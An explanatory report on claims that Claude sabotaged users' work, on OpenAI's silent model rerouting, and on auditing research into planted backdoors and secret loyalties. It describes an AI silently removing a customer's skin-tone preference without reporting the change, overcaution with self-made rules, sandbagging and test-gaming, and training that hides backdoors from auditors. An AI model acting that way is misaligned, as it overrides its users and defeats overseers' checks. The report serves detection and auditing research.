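On 24 November 2026, the developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" if people used them for machine learning research. Four days later, the post had nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor, had built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" that redirected any work meant for Claude to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini Neon. According to Pearl's *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (2026), he said that Claude would admit to a mistake when confronted but would not explain it.

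On 27 November, a developer who posts as Astropulse compared two image models trained on his own work. He had built one with Claude and trained it for 24,000 steps (rounds of adjusting the model's weights using a batch of examples). He had built the other with Gemini Neon and trained it for 4,000. He later wrote that Gemini Neon had audited his other projects and found that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". He said that removing Claude's changes made running a finished model 1.6 times faster.

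The most detailed accusation came from Keeper, a matchmaking company. Its chief executive, Jake Kozloski, posted on 27 and 28 November that Claude had secretly changed the code that predicts whom a member will find attractive. Faisal (2026) reports in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* that an audit with Gemini 4 Neon had found rules that classified skin tone as a protected field. In a test that Kozloski published, a member marked light skin and blue eyes as "very important", and the software dropped the whole entry, including the eye colour. Keeper estimated that its software had discarded the preferences of about 6.5% of the members who had written any about looks. Kozloski also accused Claude of sabotaging a model that estimates members' IQ, but Keeper was still gathering evidence for that.

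### Anthropic's reply

Edwin Wee Arbus of Anthropic's communications team answered Schirano on 25 November and posted a longer statement two days later. "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work," he wrote, though he conceded that it makes mistakes and that other AI agents might spot them. He called the hidden June limits on Fable 5 "a mistake" and said that some of the circulating screenshots came from an outdated system card, which Anthropic (2026) had revised on 11 June.

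Arbus told Schirano that Anthropic doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning when it runs the model for a customer. If true, this rules out the methods Anthropic listed in June, all of which can act on a single request. Customers can't check this. Read literally, the statement also seems to conflict with the visible safeguard that replaced the June limits, under which a weaker model still answers some requests about frontier AI development. Arbus presumably meant that Anthropic no longer degrades answers without showing a notice.

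He did confirm that Anthropic had limited Fable 5.2 in another way, by holding back some of its AI research skills in training, such as writing kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. He said this left the model roughly as capable as Claude Opus 5.5 in those skills. Anthropic rated Opus 5.5's AI research abilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, its previous top model, so a user who moved from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 should have noticed little or no decline. Because the limit is part of the weights, however, running into it triggers no classifier and therefore no notice. Anthropic has disclosed the limit in general, but users still have to guess whether it affected a particular response.

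Arbus attributed many of the other complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. He said users could ask Claude to review and remove such rules, and that Anthropic was trying to reduce the problem in future models. The behaviour also appears outside machine learning and in models without the new training limits, including Opus 5, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese article based on TechCrunch's reporting.

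Some of the complaints about research may have come from users who mistook abandoned experiments for sabotage. Kowalski's *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

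### What Keeper's logs establish

Keeper has the best evidence of the three accusers because the disputed rule was in its own production code. The published test is ordinary software that should give the same result each time, so any engineer with access to the code can repeat it. Kozloski also posted extracts from the company's Claude and Slack logs. If his account of them is accurate, Claude agreed to add the policy Keeper's staff had asked for, then later removed it without reporting the removal.

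That would show a change the engineers had not requested and did not know about. It also suggests that race or skin tone was the trigger. Some users objected to the product itself, which one called "a race and iq based dating app". But Claude could have refused openly, and Keeper could then have argued or used another tool. Instead, Keeper ran a service that ignored what some of its members had asked for.

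The logs don't show that Anthropic intended any of this. They record exchanges between Keeper's staff and Claude, and Kozloski himself reads them as evidence that Claude made up its own moral rules and used subordinate agents to disguise where they came from. Even if he is right, Anthropic's part in this remains unknown. Anthropic also had no obvious commercial reason to weaken a dating app, whereas it has admitted limiting help with AI research.

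Overcaution fits the logs fairly well. An agent on a long task often writes notes for itself or instructions for other agents, because it can't keep the whole history in context. If one note describes skin tone as a protected field, a later agent may treat that as one of the company's requirements. The loss of the eye colour suggests a crude filter that removed any entry mentioning skin. Claude could have picked up this caution from training against discrimination, without anyone at Anthropic wanting it to secretly overrule a customer. This account is only plausible, though, and Arbus hedged his own diagnosis with "as far as we can tell".

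Fable 5.2's training limits are an unlikely cause, since they concern AI research. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the limits also can't explain any change that Claude made before then. Keeper could check the dates of the changes in its version history.

Anthropic's published tests reveal little about how often Claude drops a requirement without telling anyone. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent ones to act outside its boundaries, but this is a comparison, not a rate. The Opus 5.5 system card rates the risk from misalignment as low, but that rating refers to catastrophic harm. For the earlier Opus 5, Anthropic reported that monitoring of its internal use had found no sandbagging. That is some evidence against widespread deliberate underperformance, but it covers only the company's own use of an older model, and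 the monitoring would have caught a quietly deleted preference only if it classed the deletion as sandbagging. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested before release whether Opus 5.5 could greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. Its summary did not try to assess the model's alignment.

### Why the audits prove little

Both Astropulse and Keeper relied on Gemini Neon to find Claude's faults. Gemini's maker, Google, competes with Anthropic, but the task Gemini was given is a bigger problem. Almost any large program contains slow code, needless checks and decisions that look odd to a newcomer. A model told to find sabotage will probably describe some of these as sabotage, whoever wrote the program.

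Suppose such an auditor reports sabotage in 90% of the projects that contain it and in 60% of the projects that contain only ordinary mistakes. A report then multiplies the odds of sabotage by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so a 1% chance beforehand rises to about 1.5%. Reports on several projects aren't independent evidence, because the same auditor with the same instructions tends to make the same mistake each time. These percentages are invented. To measure the real ones, an owner would have to give the auditor a control group of code by people and by other AI models, with the authors' names removed.

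The audits are still useful for finding things that an engineer can then verify. Keeper's rule discards entries regardless of what Gemini thought of it, and removing certain changes did make a program run 1.6 times faster. But the auditor can't establish why the code was written that way, and both people and models often write inefficient code.

Astropulse's image comparison has a different weakness, which is that it compares only one result from each assistant. The number of steps is a poor measure of training because batch sizes may differ. A model trained for 24,000 steps on 4 images per step processes 96,000 images, as does one trained for 4,000 steps on 24 images per step. Training runs also vary by chance, and choices such as the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, can accidentally ruin a model. Gemini would also have had an advantage if Astropulse already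 knew what had gone wrong with the first model when he built the second.

Schirano's report that Claude admitted its mistakes adds almost no evidence of sabotage. According to 凤凰网's summary of a blog post by Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, he argued that interrogating a model proves nothing, especially after a long and frustrating session, because models nearly always apologise even when they made the right choice. The Opus 5 system card notes that the model often says it cannot introspect reliably.

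Breunig also thought that Anthropic had lost the trust of people who work at the frontier of AI. The June limits make the accusation about research more believable. They are a reason to test the claim properly, but they can't make up for the lack of a comparison.

### A test that could decide it

A useful test would give Claude pairs of tasks that differ only in the suspected trigger. For example, both tasks might ask Claude to speed up the same program for multiplying large tables of numbers on the same chip. One would say the program is for a weather simulation, and the other would say it is for training a language model. File names and comments would have to match the stated purpose, while the calculation, time limit and pass mark stayed the same.

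Testers would run the two versions in random order on the same days, with the same model and settings. They should use ordinary customer accounts, to make the test harder for Anthropic to recognise. They should save every notice of a model switch, so that they don't mistake the visible fallback for a hidden limit. Where possible, a program should grade the code by measuring its speed or correctness. Human graders should see only the finished code, stripped of anything that reveals which model wrote it or which story accompanied the task. The testers should choose the tasks and the pass mark in advance, because someone who tries 20 possible triggers at the usual 5% threshold can expect one false alarm.

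The second vendor's model would do the same tasks. If its success rate also fell in the language-model version, the wording had probably made the task harder.

| Claude's results | Control model's results | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same on both versions | Same on both versions | No large effect of this trigger on these tasks |
| Worse on the AI version | Worse by a similar amount | The AI version is harder |
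| Worse on the AI version | Same on both versions | Claude responds to the trigger |
| Poor on both versions | Good on both versions | Claude lacks the skill |

The last row shows the pattern that a limit like the one Arbus described should produce. A model that never learned to write good kernels will write poor ones for weather forecasters too. If Claude writes good kernels for them and poor ones for AI developers, it has the skill, and the poor kernels have some other cause.

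The number of tasks depends mostly on how small a fall the testers want to detect. Let p₁ be the success rate without the trigger and p₂ the rate with it. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the usual formula for the number of tasks in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. For a fall from 80% to 70%,

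n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290.

A fall to 75% would need about 1,090 tasks per group, so subtle sabotage is much more expensive to detect than crude sabotage.

The formula treats the two groups as unrelated, so pairing can reduce the number of tasks needed. If the two versions of a task give the same result in 80% of pairs, about 155 pairs are enough to detect the same ten-point fall. Showing directly that Claude's fall is bigger than the control model's takes more tasks. If the control model stayed at 80% and the testers ignored the pairing, they would need about 540 tasks in each of the four groups.

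Running each task several times is useful because answers vary, but it can't replace testing different tasks. Suppose the testers run 58 tasks five times each, which also makes 290 results. If results from the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 290 results are only as informative as about 97 independent ones (290 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)).

Keeper's claim would be easier to test. The testers could ask Claude for a matching program that respects preferences about skin tone in some runs and hair colour in others, then check whether each program does so. If Claude dropped skin tone in 30% of runs and hair colour in 2%, roughly 25 runs of each would probably reveal the difference. The runs would have to be long, since Arbus links overcaution to long tasks. The testers should also record whether Claude mentions the change in its final report, because an announced refusal would be a different finding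 from a silent one.

### What a positive result would leave open

Suppose Claude succeeded in 80% of the weather tasks and 70% of the matching AI tasks, while the control model did equally well on both. Claude would evidently be responding to the trigger, but the reason would be unclear. Anthropic could have caused the drop deliberately, with a hidden instruction or a steering vector. It could also have trained Claude to be wary of dangerous AI projects and unintentionally made it try less hard on harmless ones. Claude's answers might be identical in both cases.

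Further tests could make one explanation more likely. If the effect began overnight without a new model, the most likely cause would be a change in the service, although the change could still be a bug. If the effect appeared only for accounts belonging to Anthropic's competitors, even when everyone sent the same requests, an accidental side effect of training would be hard to believe. An effect that varied across loosely related subjects and also appeared in older models would be better explained by overcaution. None of these patterns would show what anyone at Anthropic had decided.

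To establish the cause of the behaviour, an investigator would need the instructions and code the service used on the dates in question, the aims and data of the relevant training, and staff messages about the results. Those records would also show when Anthropic learned of the behaviour, which would matter even if it was accidental.

A negative result would not rule out sabotage. If Claude scored 80% on both versions with 290 tasks in each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6.5 percentage points either way, so the test could miss a smaller fall. The result would also apply only to the triggers tested. Schirano could reply that his research contained something the matched tasks left out, and Anthropic would find that hard to disprove from Claude's answers alone.

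## OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests and tests of which model answers

The developers who accused Claude in November 2026 had little evidence except the code it wrote. Nine months earlier, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had found more direct evidence in a log file. On 12 February, GPT-5.3-Codex suddenly became much slower and felt different to the user, who had been working with it since the morning. The user turned on detailed logging and posted the result as *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). A reply logged at 20:41 UTC contained the model name "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", which refers to an older and weaker model.

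The slowness alone would have been weak evidence of rerouting, because another user had reported in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* that the new model was about three times slower than its predecessor. That user hoped this was a launch-day problem.

### What OpenAI had published

OpenAI had disclosed the policy in general terms a week earlier. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, a precaution it took because it could not rule out that the model could automate serious attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor in which a fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity and a second model judges how dangerous it is. OpenAI used the results to investigate accounts and to send some high-risk traffic to "less capable models".

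The card did not name the weaker model or mention any notice to the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, warned that the monitoring might affect developers who do security work, but did not mention a change of model. A user who read both would have known that rerouting was possible, but not when it happened.

The card also gave reason to expect false alarms. In a test on borderline cases and examples that had fooled an earlier version, only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the model responses that the second stage flagged were really high-risk. Because these examples were chosen to be difficult, the false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic could be higher or lower. OpenAI had accepted the false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous requests.

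A bug apparently also caused OpenAI to flag some users wrongly, according to a commenter in a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, who wrote that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. This account is second-hand and gives no number of affected users. Someone in the earlier thread reported being rerouted again after verifying their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access. Because the monitor was so imprecise, users could not easily tell the bug from an ordinary false alarm.

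### Whether the notices arrived

In a statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it planned to notify users of rerouting "in all of our Codex surfaces", including the terminal program and the editor extension. The notifications would include a link for verifying one's identity.

OpenAI's developers added the code for the notices within days. On 16 February they added a check that compares the model the user requested with the model named in the server's reply. If the names differ, Codex shows one warning per turn that GPT-5.2 is answering. A second change, *Feat: add model reroute notification*, passes the names of both models and the reason for the switch to other programs that use Codex. This lets those programs show a notice too, though the published code does not establish that all of them did.

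The only reason on the list was high-risk cyber activity, but the developers wrote that they had kept the notification generic to allow for future uses such as "capacity planning". That would mean switching models because OpenAI was short of computing power, not for safety. A customer might object to such a switch even with a notice, especially if the price stayed the same. One commenter in usefulposter's thread called it stealing to charge for a request that a worse model had answered without the customer's consent.

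OpenAI later changed the arrangement. According to a help page from the time of GPT-5.6, Codex shows a message while it runs an extra safety check, and users can wait or retry with a faster but weaker model. The page promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", which covers only the retry option and not other ways a server could switch models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that developers using the API may instead get an error with the code "cyber_policy". This interrupts their work, but they can't mistake it for a full-strength answer.

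### What the log field proves

The log was useful because it included a model name and a time. The user could cite it instead of arguing about whether the answers felt worse, and anyone else who suspected a switch could look for the same field. It was also convincing because it counted against OpenAI, which had no reason to report GPT-5.2 falsely when the customer had asked for a better model.

If the field had read "gpt-5.3-codex", it would have been much weaker evidence of which model answered. OpenAI's server writes the name, as Anthropic's does for Claude Fable 5's fallback, so a vendor that wanted to hide a switch could return the name the customer asked for. Codex's new warning has the same weakness, since it appears only if the server reports a different name. To check the name, a customer has to examine the model's answers.

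### Comparing the answers with a trusted copy

Asking a model what it is does not identify it reliably. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) instructed three models from other companies to say they were Meta's Llama, and in most cases this hid their identity. Even without such an instruction, models usually stated their family and developer correctly, but not their size.

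In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test that does not rely on the model's own description of itself. They applied it to Meta's Llama models, which many companies host for customers. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so they could run a trusted copy and compare it with each service.

The tester sends the same prompts to the service and the trusted copy, with the same settings, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. In the main experiments, the prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue. One answer per prompt would not be enough, because even two copies of the same model will often give different answers.

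Next, the tester measures how far apart the two sets are. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same word-piece or character. If S is the average similarity, the distance is

D = S(copy, copy) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(copy, service).

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are on average as similar as answers from the same set, and D is close to zero. Suppose, for example, that each answer is a single word. The trusted copy returns "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while the service returns "yes" 60% and "no" 40%. Two answers from the copy agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two from the service with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.58. D is then 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

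Finally, the tester estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance this large. To do this, the tester can mix the two sets, divide them at random into two new sets and recalculate D, repeating the process 1,000 times. If only three of the random divisions give a distance at least as large as the real one, chance alone would produce such a distance about 0.3% of the time, and the tester can conclude that the service and the copy behave differently.

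With ten answers per prompt and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, and watermarking, which slightly biases the choice of words so that the provider can recognise its text later. The test detected swaps to a different model more easily, missing only some of those between models in the Llama family.

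The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the researchers had trained the model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia text. This is encouraging for anyone looking for a hidden behaviour, because it suggests that training a model on one subject can leave traces in its answers on others. But the researchers were not trying to avoid leaving traces, and a difference on Wikipedia text would not show what the training was for.

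### Eleven of 31 services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one of four Llama models offered by one of nine companies. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those produced by Meta's published weights. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did several of Amazon's, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

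Chance does not plausibly explain so many failures. The researchers set the risk of a false alarm at 1%, so 31 honest endpoints would produce well under one false alarm on average. They also compared each endpoint with the weights at full precision and at the commonly used 16-bit precision, and counted a failure only if the endpoint differed from both. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together, which passed. The researchers disclosed this and said they had not shared the results with any provider before publication.

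A service can fail the test without the company cheating, because providers may compress a model, change its settings or make a software mistake, and any of these can alter the answers. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from the original as a different model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, was. Its answers were also unusually alike, so a setting that reduces randomness could be part of the explanation. A large distance does not always mean worse answers either. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their scores differed. Customers still had a reason to complain, since only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that changes the answers.

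### Providers that try to avoid detection

The companies in the 2024 audit had no particular reason to expect a test. Cai and colleagues studied what a dishonest provider could do if it expected one.

The simplest trick is to substitute a slightly different model, such as a quantised (compressed) version of the original. The researchers trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantised version, using 10,000 examples of each. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although classifiers in earlier work had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Benchmark scores barely changed either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its quantised version scored 77.8%.

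A provider can also substitute only some of the answers. When a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model, the equality test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. This happens because the distance D is proportional to the square of the share of answers substituted, so substituting a fifth of them leaves only 4% of the full distance.

In this case, the tester can compensate by collecting about 6,250 answers instead of 250, which might still cost less than $25 at the prices of the 2024 audit. But a larger sample also makes harmless differences easier to detect, so a test sensitive enough to catch a careful cheat may also fail an honest provider. Cai and colleagues ran two open models on their own machines and compared the output with that of several commercial services, with randomness switched off. Over 100 prompts, the answers never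 matched exactly, probably because the services used different software and because calculations on graphics chips are not perfectly repeatable.

Log probabilities are stronger evidence of which model answered. Some services report these numbers, which show how likely the model was to produce each token (a word or part of a word) and can change even when the text stays the same. They vary slightly between chips and software versions, but changing the model's weights usually changes them more. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek reported them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, while Anthropic did not report them. A provider can avoid this check if it stops reporting them.

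| Evidence | What the tester needs | How a dishonest provider can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name in the reply | A log | Return the requested name |
| The model's own account of itself | A few questions | Tell the model to give another name |
| Benchmark score | Published scores | Use the real model for known questions |
| Equality test | A trusted copy and about 250 answers from each side | Substitute only some of the answers |
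| Log probabilities | A trusted copy and a service that reports them | Stop reporting them |

### When nobody outside has a copy

The last two methods in the table need a trusted copy of the model, and outsiders don't have one for GPT-5.3-Codex or any other closed model. To test resellers, researchers have used the vendor's official service as the trusted copy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5. The researchers applied the equality test to three of them, with eight model configurations and four benchmarks. One service's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers that differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The researchers warn that passing the test does not certify a service, because the result covers only the prompts they used.

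*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) extends the approach to 16 models from ten families. Its method checks for substitution, and is also meant to identify the model that is answering and estimate the share of requests a reseller diverts. These tests can detect a switch by a reseller but not one by OpenAI itself, because they rely on OpenAI's own service being genuine.

To test the vendor, a customer needs something else to compare with, such as the same service at an earlier date. This comparison can show that the answers have changed, but vendors also change models for good reasons, and the fine-tuning result suggests that even a small update could trigger the test. Frequent testing also adds false alarms. A customer who tests once a month with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time has a 46% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

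Comparing two accounts at the same time is better for this purpose. If a developer with a flagged account and a colleague with an unflagged one send the same prompts in the same hour, a model update should affect both. A clear difference in the answers would suggest that the vendor treats the accounts differently, although the vendor might be releasing an update to some customers before others. This test needs no trusted copy, and it could have exposed the Codex rerouting even if the log field had been false.

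A tester can also compare the suspicious answers with those of the likely substitute, which in February 2026 would have been GPT-5.2. If answers from the slow session matched GPT-5.2's but differed from those the same user had received that morning, a switch would be the most natural explanation. The tester would need to have saved the morning's answers, and the comparison can't be repeated once the models are withdrawn. By June, OpenAI had removed both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, according to the title of a forum thread in which KenkoGeek (2026) asked OpenAI to bring GPT-5.3-Codex back.

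Knowing which model answered also doesn't reveal how much it reasoned. Many models reason before they answer, and customers pay for that reasoning but often can't see it. A vendor could use the right model and cut the reasoning short. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (November 2026) proposes a way to audit this without a trusted copy. It relies on exchangeability, the same principle that justifies mixing the two sets in the equality test. If two sets of answers come from the same process, swapping answers between them should make no difference.

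### When the provider recognises the tester

All of these comparisons assume that the tester gets the same service as everyone else. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could break that assumption by comparing each prompt with a list of known benchmark questions, then sending matches to the real model and the rest to a cheaper one. Volkswagen's software similarly detected official tests and ran the cars differently during them.

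The equality test works with any prompts, including a company's own, so a tester can easily avoid published questions. But the tester has to send each prompt about ten times, which few ordinary customers do, so a provider could detect the test by watching for repetition. Spreading the requests over several accounts and days would make the repetition harder to notice, though the model might change in the meantime. With attestation, testers wouldn't need to disguise their requests, but the vendor has to agree to provide it.

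A test of Codex could have given the wrong result without any deception by OpenAI, because the rerouting depended on signs of risky security work. An auditor who opened a new account and asked for continuations of Wikipedia articles would probably have reached GPT-5.3-Codex every time and reported that the service was genuine. To detect the rerouting, the auditor would have needed the kind of security-related prompts that triggered it, and preferably the affected customer's own account. The account matters even more under OpenAI's later rules, because a series of risky requests can trigger extra checks on all of a customer's requests for a while, even those unrelated to security.

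## Experiments with planted secret loyalties

When an outsider tests a commercial AI model and finds nothing, only the vendor knows whether there was anything to find. To avoid this problem, one team of researchers trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to discover it. An audit's success rate can be measured only in this setting, because the first team knows what the auditors should find.

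*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) showed that backdoors trained into language models can survive standard safety training. Adversarial training, which looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them, could teach the model to hide the backdoor instead of removing it. Later work detected these backdoors with simple measurements of the models' activations, but Lamerton and Roger (2026) caution in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that this may not work on models trained to resist detection.

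In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game. They had trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training in place of human judges, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about its hidden objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read answers, did not.

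Four teams are too few to give a success rate, and people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore began to replace the human teams with AI agents. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that one agent found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that anyone can repeat. It consists of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each playing a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others need a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another slightly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and a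 third expresses scepticism about AI regulation when the user brings up a specific law.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing how evaluators had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

At first, many of these models described their behaviour when asked. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' post announcing the benchmark, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. To stop this, the researchers had one AI model try to extract confessions and another rewrite those confessions so that they revealed nothing. They then trained the models on the rewritten answers. In a stricter version, they also used the original confessions as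 examples of what not to write, which reduced the confession rates to about 2% and 1% respectively. The 56 models cover 14 behaviours, each planted in two ways and hidden in two ways. The researchers later found a fault in the data for the stricter version, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The success rates below come from the repeated experiments.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write system prompts and hold conversations with the target. After writing 25,000 tokens of its own, it had to name ten behaviours the target might have. It succeeded if a grading model judged any of the ten correct. The agent made 16 attempts on each target with each of 13 sets of tools.

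| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | The target continues many pieces of raw text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | The target writes the user's messages in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | The target continues many answers whose opening words the auditor has supplied | 51.6% |
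| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | The agent writes each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | An auditing program supplies 50 summaries of its own test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A steering vector pushes the target towards honest answers | 22.3% |

User sampling, in which the target writes the user's part of a conversation, exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting, and none of the tools that read or changed the target's activations helped. The target had been trained on conversations in which the user worked at Anthropic, so the users it wrote often claimed to work there. The agent then tried that claim in its own prompts and compared the answers with those given to people from other AI companies. It identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on models without the stricter training against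 confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues give no such count for models with that training. A vendor that treated a competitor's employees worse would be using the same kind of trigger, and an auditor might find it this way without guessing it first.

The three best tools count as black-box because they don't use the model's weights. But they require control over the exact text that enters the model, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and hosted chat services usually add those markers themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues compare the agent's basic chat access to what most commercial services offer, so 35.5% is the closest figure for an ordinary customer.

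The agent had some advantages in reaching even that figure. It knew that every target had a planted behaviour, and it had ten guesses. The benchmark contains no clean models, so it can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly report a planted behaviour in one.

### Why training method and tools matter

How the researchers trained a target model affected the results more than most tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts against document-trained models with the milder training against confessions. Against conversation-trained models with the stricter training, it succeeded on 22.2%, and no tool raised its success rate there by more than 2.1 percentage points. The second group is probably more like the models of a vendor that wants to hide something, because demonstrating the desired answers is an ordinary way to fine-tune a model.

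These rates determine how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds such behaviours 58% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

If it finds them only 22.2% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%.

White-box tools gave mixed results. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stricter training. One of these tools, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activations into features that people can label. For one of the models trained to express scepticism about AI regulation, the labels included AI governance and criticism of government. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts without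 these labels, 8 with them, and 15 with automated text completion.

A tool can produce good evidence when researchers test it alone and still not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes:

- The agent often neglects a useful tool. In two thirds of the attempts where it could have used text completion, it never did. The automated version helps because it generates up to 100 prompts at a time.
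- Misleading output diverts the agent. Under honesty steering, targets often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued them. When it read Petri's summaries, it tested the target about a third as often as usual, and half of those attempts went on to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.
- The agent sees the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The sparse autoencoder listed features about competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

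Human auditors could make the same mistakes, but a more capable agent would probably make fewer, and much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are now available.

The white-box tools have also improved. *AuditBench*'s honesty steering found 35% to 39% of the behaviours in document-trained models, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 83% to 91% with a better-built steering tool. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted hundreds of known behaviours in copies of Llama and trained a small add-on that made each copy describe its own behaviour. When they attached the add-on to the AuditBench models, which were not used to train it, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. Both methods require the weights, but black-box methods remain competitive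 in other experiments. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep secrets in three settings, and black-box methods worked best in two of them.

### A loyalty to one politician

A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. A product may already have had one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a leading commercial model consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this alone does not show that anyone planted the behaviour.

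Lamerton and Roger planted a much more dangerous loyalty with a narrow trigger. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights) to favour a politician they do not name. When a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards political violence or sabotage. In other conversations it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

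To make the trigger narrow, the researchers wrote about 60,000 training conversations of three kinds. In the first, an extremist supported the chosen politician and the model encouraged the plan. In the second, a moderate user supported the same politician and the model refused to help with anything harmful. In the third, an extremist supported a different politician and the model again refused. In new conversations containing the trigger, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% of conversations with a moderate user and 1% of those about another politician.

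The refusals were important for concealing the behaviour. The researchers trained another 7-billion-weight model without them, and it also encouraged extremists in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the favoured politician, and in 39% of conversations where the user wanted to act against the favoured politician. If a vendor trained a behaviour carelessly, it could similarly appear in unintended situations, where an auditor could notice it.

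### What the auditors had to know

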